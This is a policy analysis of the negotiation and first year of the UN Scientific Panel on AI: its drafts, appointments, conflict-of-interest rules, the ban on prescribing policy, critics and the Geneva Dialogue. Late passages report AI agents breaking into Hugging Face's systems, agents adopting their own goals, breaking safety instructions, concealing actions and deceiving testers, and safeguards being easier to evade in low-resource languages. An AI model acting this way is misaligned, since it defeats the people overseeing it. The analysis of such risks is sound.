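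CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer and internet companies, also asked for mechanisms to prevent "undue political interference", and thought it essential for the panel to include industry representatives. It proposed making both committees "multistakeholder", the UN's term for bodies in which companies, campaigners and academics take part alongside governments. Its edits would also have changed the panel's task from providing scientific assessments to promoting scientific understanding, which is vaguer and need not involve assessing anything.

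The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) was more concerned about duplication. It wanted the text to state clearly that the panel would do no new research and would draw on bodies such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes. States accepted the first request. The elements paper would have let the panel "initiate targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity, but the final resolution limits it to synthesising and analysing existing research.

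### A plenary that lasted three weeks

In the first revision, dated 15 May, the co-facilitators dropped the Advisory Committee and put all the experts in a single panel of 40. States would meet separately in a new body, the Plenary on AI. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the Plenary as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input.

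The Plenary would also have indirectly helped choose the experts. Member states would have nominated candidates, and the Plenary would have elected ten of them to an Independent Appointment Committee. The Secretary-General would have added ten more, and the committee would have picked the panel. A government that wanted a friendly expert on the panel would therefore have needed to get its candidate onto the committee, and that person would have had to persuade most of the other 19 members.

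This arrangement would have separated politics from scientific assessment more clearly than the zero draft did. Governments would have had their own body for political discussion, and nobody they elected would have helped write the report. But it would also have given governments a standing institution whose powers the Assembly could have expanded later. After discussing the report each year, the plenary might eventually have asked to approve it.

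The second revision, of 4 June, replaced the Plenary with a yearly update from the panel at a hearing of the General Assembly. The Plenary's removal is consistent with Oweke's account of richer states opposing any channel for government influence, though the public record does not name the delegations that objected. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations only that the new draft combined states' edits with "bridging proposals" on the points where states disagreed.

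Unlike a plenary, a hearing has no agenda of its own and no permanent delegates who learn the subject over several years, as SBSTA's do in the climate negotiations. This makes it hard for governments to put steady pressure on the experts. It also means few officials will get to know the panel's work well. Hughes counted such familiarity among the benefits of the IPCC's procedures.

Few were satisfied with the second revision. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights and technology organisation Global Partners Digital, called it a "clear regression" because it removed the Independent Appointment Committee and gave states a larger part in appointments. According to the same article, the Group of 77 and China had said they could not support the draft, and wanted more emphasis on states and more help for developing countries with their national AI policies.

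The third revision, compared with its predecessor in Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), moved towards the Group of 77's position. It allowed up to two hearings a year and asked UN agencies to help countries build AI skills and institutions. The text published by the United Nations also called for "balanced geographic representation" on the panel. At the adoption in August, the Group of 77 called capacity-building its first priority and said it had shown "considerable flexibility". The bloc seems to have given up the IPCC-style structure it wanted in return for practical help and a fairer share of the seats, although no delegation has publicly described the deal that way.

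### Choosing the forty

From the second revision onwards, the Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people to the General Assembly, which appoints them. Global Partners Digital's criticism that this favoured states is only half right, because the Assembly makes the final decision but the Secretary-General picks the names. Under the first revision, the committee picking the names would have included people elected by governments.

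The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, as revised in June, described the list of names put to the Assembly as a "closed list". The word "closed" was removed three weeks later, and the final text does not specify what happens if the Assembly objects to one name. This had little practical effect, because the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a group in February 2026.

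Delegations cared a good deal about who could nominate experts. The second and third revisions directed the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates put forward by member states, as well as to others. The fourth dropped this and asked instead for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The final resolution includes both. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that Iran had said openly that choosing the experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and that others quietly agreed. Due consideration gives governments much less than authority over the choice, but it does give them grounds for complaint if the Secretary-General ignores their nominees.

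The resolution limits the panel to two members of the same nationality and two from the same employer or institution. The third revision had limited only nationality. The fourth replaced that limit with one on affiliation, which would have allowed a dozen Americans from different universities. The final text includes both limits, so members must come from at least 20 countries. Rahimi-Midani worries that this will exclude talented people. It probably will, since AI research is concentrated in a few countries, but governments elsewhere would be unlikely to trust a panel dominated by Americans and Chinese. Expert panels often face this conflict between credibility and legitimacy.

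### Conflicts of interest

The duty to declare conflicts of interest became weaker before it became stronger. The zero draft required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated. Article 19 and its co-signatories wanted disclosure to continue after appointment. The co-facilitators' second revision made this change and also covered "potential and perceived" conflicts, but it made all disclosure voluntary, though encouraged.

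Three weeks later, the draft again required disclosure, and the final text kept this requirement. Members must declare their interests on nomination and throughout their term. The final text omits the earlier reference to potential and perceived conflicts, but it still covers any interest that "may affect impartiality or independence".

Oweke recalls broad agreement that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, in contrast to the quarrel over governments. The resolution provides only limited protection. Morse and colleagues had proposed barring company employees from their expert committee, but the resolution does not bar them from the panel. It also does not specify what should happen once someone declares a conflict of interest, whereas the ozone treaty's technology panel can exclude a member from particular work. Members' declarations need not be public, although donors'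 contributions to the UN Panel must be.

Business groups therefore did fairly well, even though they did not get reserved seats. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members appointed in 2026 had their main jobs at large American technology companies, and he doubts that the panel can be insulated from the industry under these conditions. At an Assembly hearing, the EU asked how the panel manages such conflicts of interest in practice, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement*.

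### "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"

The zero draft proposed an annual report on "key AI research trends" and did not mention policy. The Group of 77 had called for "policy-relevant" assessments in February, and the first revision added that term. The second revision added "non-prescriptive" (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The resolution kept the full phrase, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", unchanged.

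The draft that removed the Plenary also banned the panel from prescribing policy. Governments would lose the body in which they could have criticised the panel regularly, but gain a written limit on what the panel could tell them to do. The two changes may have been part of a bargain, or the co-facilitators may simply have received them in the same batch of edits.

The UN Panel's wording is close to the IPCC's but sensibly leaves out the promise to be neutral about policy, which is also in the Safety Report. The Panel only has to avoid prescribing policy, which is easier than staying neutral about it.

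IPCC delegates enforce the ban on prescribing policy by objecting to sentences during the approval session. Nobody has this job for the UN Panel, so its experts have to enforce the ban themselves. A government that thinks a report prescribes policy can complain at a hearing or at the Dialogue, but the report will already be public or under the panel's control.

### What governments kept

The UN General Assembly's final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives no government or UN body the power to approve or amend the panel's reports, which is the largest difference from the IPCC. The panel's members write the annual report and present it at the Global Dialogue. They can also publish shorter thematic briefs when they choose.

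Governments have more influence over the questions the panel studies. The resolution names the panel's subjects as the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, which covers nearly everything, but excludes military uses. This exclusion grew during the talks. In the second revision it was a passing phrase about the Compact. In the third, the co-facilitators stated that the resolution did not touch on military AI, and in the fourth they extended the limit to all the panel's activities.

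Global Partners Digital objected that many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or an army attack one. The panel can presumably assess what criminals might do with the model, but not what a state's cyber forces might do, although the evidence about the model's abilities would be the same. States thus excluded military uses, which may be the most dangerous, from the panel's remit before it had any members, about as completely as line-by-line approval could have.

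Beyond this, the panel sets its own agenda. The elements paper would have let participants in the Dialogue suggest topics for assessment, and the zero draft would have had the Dialogue's chairs pass these suggestions on. Neither provision is in the resolution. Governments can still raise topics at the hearings, whose stated purpose is "to hear views", but the experts do not have to act on them.

Governments also disagreed about money and staff for the panel. The zero draft named three UN bodies to support it: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The co-facilitators left out these names from the second revision onward. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for donors and responsibility over AI, and that some lobbied governments during the talks to strengthen their own mandates. Governments did not want the digital technologies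 office to run the secretariat alone. They asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system and barred UN employees from serving on the panel.

In Oweke's view, governments were therefore insulating the panel from the UN as well as from companies and one another. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves the panel dependent on a fragmented UN system and without its own budget. The secretariat has to work "within existing resources", and any further funding depends on voluntary gifts from states, foundations and companies. A technology firm could legally help fund the body that assesses its products, as long as the gift is public.

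States also control when the panel reports and whether it continues. Its annual report is due at the Dialogue, which will be held alongside existing UN events in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews the Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027. The first members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could change or close the panel before those terms end. Earlier drafts had made the review compulsory. The Group of 77 did not want a review, but only got "shall" changed to "may".

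### No rules of procedure

The resolution leaves much of the panel's procedure open. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. But the resolution does not specify whether they should decide by consensus or by vote, who should review their drafts, or how to record a dissent. It also gives no guidance on using research that has not been peer reviewed, which accounts for much of the work on advanced AI.

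In the IPCC, a plenary of governments writes such rules. Oweke thinks that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". The drafts partly support this view, since the second revision had fewer details than the first and most of the removed details were never restored.

The lack of procedural rules protects the experts from governments in one respect, because no delegation can use such a rule to hold up a report. But it gives them little protection from anyone else. If a co-chair rewrote a working group's findings, or a member with a declared conflict refused to leave the room, the other members would have no rule to cite until they wrote one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that after the appointments in February 2026, Britain's delegate urged the members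 to settle their methods "between themselves" and publish them.

### The Dialogue and the shrinking declaration

The Global Dialogue is the political part of the arrangement and cannot make rules. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners meet for up to two days a year to compare policies and hear the panel's report. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary.

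The Group of 77 had wanted to go further, with a separate track in which governments alone would discuss regulation and standards, and with results such as policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. Business and civil society, which disagreed about much else, both resisted this. The ICC wanted non-binding outcomes so that participants could compare experience without being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Article 19 and its co-signatories feared that states would use the Dialogue to regulate AI through agreements negotiated among themselves. They already had some reason to feel excluded, since by Rahimi-Midani's count, people outside government were invited to the talks only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

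Most of the later bargaining over the Dialogue concerned one paragraph, which dealt with whether the Dialogue should lead to a text agreed by governments. The first revision provided for a declaration on AI governance that the General Assembly would adopt. In the second, the co-facilitators replaced the declaration with a chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact. In the third, they proposed a full Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes as a contentious point. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, but governments quote them for years and later negotiators start from their wording.

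CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the resolution became a declaration again in the fourth revision. Governments would negotiate it, and companies and other groups could endorse it afterwards. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández sent this version to every delegation as the final draft under a "silence procedure", meaning it would count as agreed unless somebody objected by 1 p.m. the next day.

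Somebody evidently objected, because the talks continued for another five weeks. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the UN's list of documents, shows a fifth revision on 1 August. The text that the Assembly adopted no longer includes the declaration. Instead, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, as input to the review of the Compact.

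The Dialogue is more than a forum for discussion, because governments have committed to seeking an agreed position in 2027. Companies and campaigners can be excluded from that process. Consultations are less formal than negotiations, and common understandings do not have to be set out in an adopted document, but some states will surely push for a written text.

The panel will have produced two annual reports by then if it keeps to its schedule, but the paragraph on common understandings does not mention them. Under that paragraph, the co-chairs are to take account of the summaries of earlier Dialogues and of contributions from other stakeholders, so the panel's findings are guaranteed a place in the consultations only if a co-chair has put them in a summary. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, the parties must base their reviews of the rules on the available scientific and technical information.

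## The UN scientific panel in its first year, 2026

The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They had less than five months to write a report for the first Global Dialogue, and most did not know each other.

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 40 members from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most the resolution allows. Eight members come from African countries, whereas only three African governments can nominate anyone to the Safety Report's advisory panel. Iran, Israel and Russia have one member each. All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

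The panel's members first met online on 3 March. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them that the world was looking to them for clarity, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members elected Bengio as one co-chair. The other is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize and has spent years documenting how social media spreads lies.

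### How the members worked

The resolution left the Panel to decide most of its own procedure. On 19 June, at the first hearing where governments could question the co-chairs, Bengio described what the members had chosen. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), they formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Members ranked the groups and joined those where they thought their expertise would help most. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings.

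Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the text. All 40 members met online every week. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team to make urgent decisions, and the other members could attend its meetings.

Bengio therefore has much less power on the UN Panel than he has over the Safety Report, where he chooses the writers and makes the final decisions. On the Panel, he has a co-chair and 38 colleagues who can read everything and attend any meeting.

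His account covered who drafted and who met, but not how the members settled disagreements. At the same hearing, the EU's delegate asked about this and about how the report would reflect such disagreements. The report's description of its own preparation mentions no voting rule, definition of consensus, or outside review. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might later set up a way to consult other experts. IPCC authors have to answer comments from outside experts on two full drafts, and even the Safety Report's much faster process includes external reviewers.

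Ressa said at the launch that the panel's members had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures went only to May, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Money and staff

The resolution gave the Panel no budget of its own. Its first donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund. At the June hearing Bengio, a co-chair, asked governments to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid. The Panel's findings may make some of those governments' policies look bad.

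The Panel's secretariat is in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates it. Three people from the United Nations University help draft and edit the Panel's texts. They answer to the Panel on content and wording, and to the university only on administrative matters. This is a sensible precaution because the digital office has its own policies to promote.

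The precaution does not cover the nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including the human rights office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, whom the report names without explaining what they did. Some of these bodies compete for a larger role in AI policy. The omission hardly matters if the rapporteurs only took notes, but readers would want to know if they drafted passages about their own agencies' work.

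### A broad consensus

The Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July. According to its disclaimer, the members had full discretion over the content, and the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government. The disclaimer describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

Ressa described the same agreement differently, telling reporters that every finding had cleared a high bar and that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". If members need not endorse every point, some findings may lack full support, but the report does not identify them or show whether one of the 40 members doubted a finding or fifteen did. In the Safety Report and the IPCC, a dissenter can at least ask for a footnote.

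She also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because scientists who have to agree tend to settle on moderate positions. The warning is fair, and it resembles the complaint that the IPCC's consensus hid the risk of rapid sea-level rise.

The report also has no scale of confidence or likelihood like the IPCC's. In the executive summary, the Panel warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A few paragraphs earlier, it suggests that AI agents "may lead to significant economic and scientific benefits". Because the Panel uses "may" for both, a minister cannot tell whether its members consider the two about equally likely.

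That difference could decide a policy, because a government choosing whether to act needs to know whether "may" means a 2 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance. The vagueness is defensible in some cases, because nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe caused by AI. In those cases, the Panel could have said that the outcome was possible and that it had no basis for estimating how likely it was.

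The report handles uncertainty better where it discusses particular evidence. One study found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel gives both results and suggests that different institutions may explain the difference. A closing section lists seven areas where its members cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether gains on individual tasks will add up to a more productive economy. The section also covers biological and chemical weapons, where the Panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous organisms but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

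### The limits of the mandate

States excluded military AI from the Panel's work. The members interpret this exclusion in a short section on the scope of the mandate, where they quote the resolution and conclude that they cannot assess the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain. They still cover misuse by non-state actors. By explaining the limit, the Panel at least lets readers know that governments excluded a serious danger, so they don't assume the experts considered it unimportant.

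The Panel offered governments more say over its agenda than the resolution required. The resolution lets the experts choose their subjects and hear governments' views. In a section on next steps, the experts also promise to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and say they stand ready "to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This may make the Panel more useful, but the offer does not specify how states would set a task or whether the experts could refuse one. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, the parties put questions to their experts by formal decision.

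### Which findings are recommendations?

The Panel describes itself as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Five of its statements about governance show how closely it kept to this. Each is a description, conditional advice that reaching a certain goal requires a certain step, or a directive.

| Statement in the Preliminary Report | Kind |
|---|---|
| More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness" | Description |
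| Closing the digital divide "will require new mechanisms" for fitting AI to its context | Conditional advice |
| "A balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary codes and standards | Conditional in form |
| The unit of evaluation "must be the deployed system", not the model alone | Directive about method |
| The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it | Directive about policy |

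The description makes voluntary company rules look weak, but it contains no recommendation. The advice about the digital divide depends on a goal, so a government that does not share that goal can ignore the advice.

The sentence about a balanced approach also applies to everyone despite its conditional wording, because nobody aims for an unbalanced policy. A government that relies entirely on voluntary codes would conclude from it that its approach is unbalanced. The executive summary similarly states that realising AI's full benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance". When every reader already shares a goal, stating that the goal requires something is much the same as recommending it.

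The word "must" does not reliably show which statements are prescriptive. In the sentence about evaluation, it is used to advise testers to examine an AI model together with its tools and users, because a model that is harmless alone may be dangerous once it can send emails and run code. This is technical advice of the kind the ozone treaty's experts give. The sentence about the most urgent shift contains neither "must" nor "should", but it ranks governments' priorities for them and prescribes what to regulate. Delegates at an IPCC approval session would probably have removed or reworded it.

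The Panel also comes close to prescription in a passage on dialogue between companies, governments and scientists. It calls such dialogue "critical", judges existing venues too partial and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". The idea is reasonable, and the passage lists several alternatives, but the UN appointed the Panel's experts, so they are not the most obvious people to judge whether the UN is suitable.

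The Panel does much better in a table comparing four degrees of openness in AI models. A company that keeps its model private has the most power to prevent misuse, though the Panel considers even this power insufficient at present. Outsiders have no control over such a model. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, outsiders can adapt it, but the company can do almost nothing to stop misuse. The table sets out what a government would gain and lose under each arrangement without choosing one, which is close to the map of routes that Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted from the IPCC.

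In its governance findings, the Panel broke the ban on prescribing policy only a few times, mostly in general terms, and never named a law that a state should pass. These directives are of little help to a minister because the Panel does not compare them with the alternatives.

### What people said at the launch

Guterres opened the 1 July press conference by presenting the Panel as the first "global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He then drew what he called a single lesson from its work: the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. So he told governments, "do not wait".

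The report does not contain this lesson. Its account of the evidence dilemma also covers the problem of acting on insufficient evidence, which Guterres left out. As Secretary-General he was free to argue for a policy, and he left the room before the co-chairs spoke out of respect for the Panel's independence. But UN News' *'The science is here'* took its headline from his remarks and reported his advice alongside the Panel's findings, so a casual reader could easily mistake his view for the Panel's.

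In a press release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Ressa, as co-chair, warning that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high". The report's executive summary calls the risks only "considerable", and whether they are too high depends on what people would give up to reduce them. In the same release, Gill said the report's account of inequality was "independently verified". The report's authors were independent of governments, but the report doesn't indicate that anyone else verified the account.

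Both co-chairs were careful when reporters asked for recommendations. An Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because in June the US Department of Commerce had forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and that doing so would make its work "very politicized" and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence.

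Ressa added that the report's restraint made it "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She said that prescriptions would come the following week in Geneva, but the Dialogue there has no power to make rules. She later argued that citizens should press governments that failed to act, but said she was no longer speaking as co-chair.

Some governments had wanted advice from the Panel as well as findings. At the June hearing, Uruguay's delegate asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Brazil's delegate expected recommendations too. Developing countries had helped negotiate the ban on prescription, which forbids such advice, less than a year earlier. The EU's delegate asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings clearly called for a response "without overstepping its mandate".

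### Has the Panel shown that it is independent?

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), does not allege that a government or company captured the Panel. One of the researchers, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the Panel.

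The report names the donors but omits how much each gave, in what form and on what conditions. It includes no declarations of members' interests. Among other institutions, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues favour publication because the Panel itself warns about the concentration of power in a few companies.

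They also ask whether governments can filter the Panel's findings, as they can in the IPCC. The resolution gives governments no such power. In September, the Panel stated that the secretariat did not direct its scientific work and that its findings were "not subject to UN review or approval". This answers the question about formal control, but the statement does not cover donors' conditions or members' interests, so the criticism about companies remains unanswered.

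Ressa had already told the Assembly in June that the members had felt pressure from governments and from a field that depends heavily on industry money, and that they had "held the line". She may well be right, but Tucker and colleagues consider this kind of assurance insufficient evidence. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would let outsiders judge for themselves.

Another objection, from Tucker and colleagues, is that much of the Panel's evidence is too close to the developers. The Panel warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it relies on benchmark scores and on an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The objection is only partly fair, because the benchmark chart uses data from Epoch AI, a research group, and the doubling estimate comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator,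 neither of which builds frontier models. But outside evaluators depend on the access developers give them, and the Panel could have explained how it allowed for this.

Tucker and colleagues also think the report emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of harm that existing systems already cause. They suspect this reflects the interests of some prominent members. The table of contents offers limited support for their view of the report's emphasis. Five of the eight main findings deal mainly with unequal inputs and outcomes, countries' capacity to influence AI, the conditions that make it useful, the erosion of shared facts, and human rights. Their stronger point is that the Panel never explains how it chose and ranked its subjects. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had picked the most pressing themes for policy, but he did not say what made one theme more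 pressing than another.

The critics want the Panel to publish its method, meeting summaries and responses to feedback. They also want it to show disagreement, give calibrated confidence levels and have a committee that can exclude members with conflicts of interest. They want governments to pool their funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report, and to separate the secretariat clearly from the UN's digital office. Most of these changes would protect the Panel without slowing it down much. Records of deliberations are the exception, because members may speak less freely if their governments or employers can read who said what.

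### Who is responsible for an AI system?

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to the report's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier official definitions:

- In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy.
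- In 2023 the OECD dropped both phrases.
- In 2024 the EU put "designed to operate" back, but not the reference to humans.
- In 2026 the UN Panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning design or objectives.

Salvaggio argues that this kind of wording hides the people who build AI. His example is the report's statement that chatbots "have developed" sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. He says companies trained their models on human ratings that rewarded agreeable answers, and executives then released the products. Regulators can act against a company, though not a chatbot, by fining it or ordering it to change how it trains a model.

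Salvaggio's argument resembles the American committee's 1996 point about studies of drunk driving, but he applies it to a definition. He contrasts the Panel with the IPCC, whose authors regularly attribute global warming to human activity and see this as science.

Salvaggio overstates how far the report leaves people out. The Panel writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It also identifies decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of harm to the information people rely on, in a sentence Salvaggio himself praises. His argument is weaker when he treats deceptive behaviour purely as something engineers put there. Developers choose the training methods, but they do not always foresee or want the behaviour that results, which is why the Panel considers it dangerous. The Panel could keep the warning and still name the companies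 responsible, for instance by writing that developers have trained models that deceive their testers.

### A diagnosis without remedies

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, makes a more political criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026). He credits the Panel with documenting how a few companies and countries control the chips, data and talent behind AI. According to figures in the report, 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States. But he complains that the Panel "fails to recommend reforms" that would redistribute this control.

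The Panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend reforms, so on this point McNeil is criticizing it for following its mandate. When a Canadian reporter asked about the power of technology companies, Ressa said that the Panel provides evidence and options and that governments decide.

McNeil also makes a criticism that cannot be answered by citing the Panel's mandate. He says the options the Panel does mention mostly bring more countries into the existing market. In its passages on concentration and the AI divide, the Panel discusses attracting private investment, subsidised access to companies' models, freely downloadable models, and coalitions of countries that pool their resources. It adds that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help. A country could pursue these options, build its own data centre and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models.

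Those passages do not examine what would happen if governments broke up dominant suppliers or forced them to share their infrastructure. Leaving out these measures steers readers towards the remaining options, much as the IPCC's scenarios steered governments towards burying carbon dioxide. The ban on prescription allowed the Panel to describe the measures' likely effects without recommending them, and the Panel could still do so in its next report.

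### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after the Panel published its report. A weekend fell in between, so delegations had little time to study its 58 pages or consult their ministries. The report also came too late to shape the agenda, which the organisers had already arranged around themes from the resolution, including AI's implications for society and the gaps in countries' capacity.

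eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the programme gave the Panel an hour, directly after the opening ceremony. CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) called the presentation a central highlight of the day. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, repeated Bengio's remark that intelligence brings power when she spoke to reporters, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres used the opening to call for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's, as reported by Zhang (2026), in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*.

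Attendance at the Dialogue was high, though counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, more than five times as many countries attended the Dialogue as advise on the Safety Report.

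The legal scholars found little common ground on principles in the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy grounded in international human rights law, while the statements of the Group of 77, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Governments also said little about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. The recurring theme was access to the technology and the ability to govern it.

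### What the summary took from the report

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, published their summary in September. The summary is the only guaranteed way for the Panel's work to reach the 2027 consultations. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw agreement emerging, several of which resemble the Panel's findings.

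| The Panel's report, July | The areas of convergence, September |
|---|---|
| The AI divide concerns capacity as well as access | Countries need capacity, "not access alone" |
| Computing power, data and skills are unevenly spread | These divides decide who can develop and govern AI |
| AI affects human rights, including children's | Protecting rights, and children in particular, is essential |
| A UN platform is a promising option for dialogue | The UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" |
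| A few companies and countries dominate advanced AI | No single government or company can govern AI alone |
| AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure it | Not included |
| Reliable methods for controlling autonomous AI are lacking | Not included |

The closest match is the distinction between access and capacity, one of the Panel's eight main findings. It is hard to credit the Panel with this, because developing countries had already called capacity-building their first priority in 2025 and the resolution had made it one of the Dialogue's subjects. The report probably gave delegates evidence for a point they already wanted to make.

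The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for its *Preliminary Report* gives as the central warning that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities. The four areas of convergence omit this warning and mention risks only in general terms, as something to weigh against opportunities. Governments did not dispute the warning or try to weaken it in the report, as they might have at an IPCC approval session, since they could agree about other things instead.

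### The thematic briefs

On 21 September, the Panel released its first thematic brief, about the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The members issued an unedited version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, rather than waiting for the next annual report.

The brief is more careful about uncertainty than the July report. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and it separates what happened in the summer from what might happen with more capable systems. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

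They give two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. Better security would deal with the first problem, but might not deal with the second if agents learn to understand the safeguards and plan around them. Both explanations trace the incident to human decisions, which partly answers Salvaggio.

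The brief also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". States normally use this term for threats to international peace, and two days later Bengio spoke to the Security Council, the UN's most powerful body. The incident was civilian, so the brief respects the ban on military subjects. Still, the Panel had brought a subject that was not among the areas of convergence in Geneva closer to the Council.

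By 20 November the Panel had published another brief, on how countries can build AI capacity. Its main finding, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is that countries do not need to develop the most advanced models themselves. Systems designed for particular tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits. In some languages with little digital text, users can get around a model's safety protections more easily than in English. Countries can check this themselves by writing tests with native speakers.

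This brief addresses the subject on which governments agreed most in Geneva, and which the Group of 77 had asked about in June. The July report named other subjects for future briefs, including the environment and child safety, though its list was not meant to be complete. The Panel may have changed its priorities after listening to governments, as it had promised to do. If so, governments have some influence over the Panel's questions without formal power to set them. The finding that there are several routes to capacity is useful to countries that cannot afford to build the largest models.

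### New York and the 2027 review

On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold the consultations on "common understandings" before the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), by Joris de Mooij of New York University, recommends that the new chairs use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations. He notes that the first chairs had to design the Geneva meeting carefully to keep every government's support. Even so, the chairs' summary recorded differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

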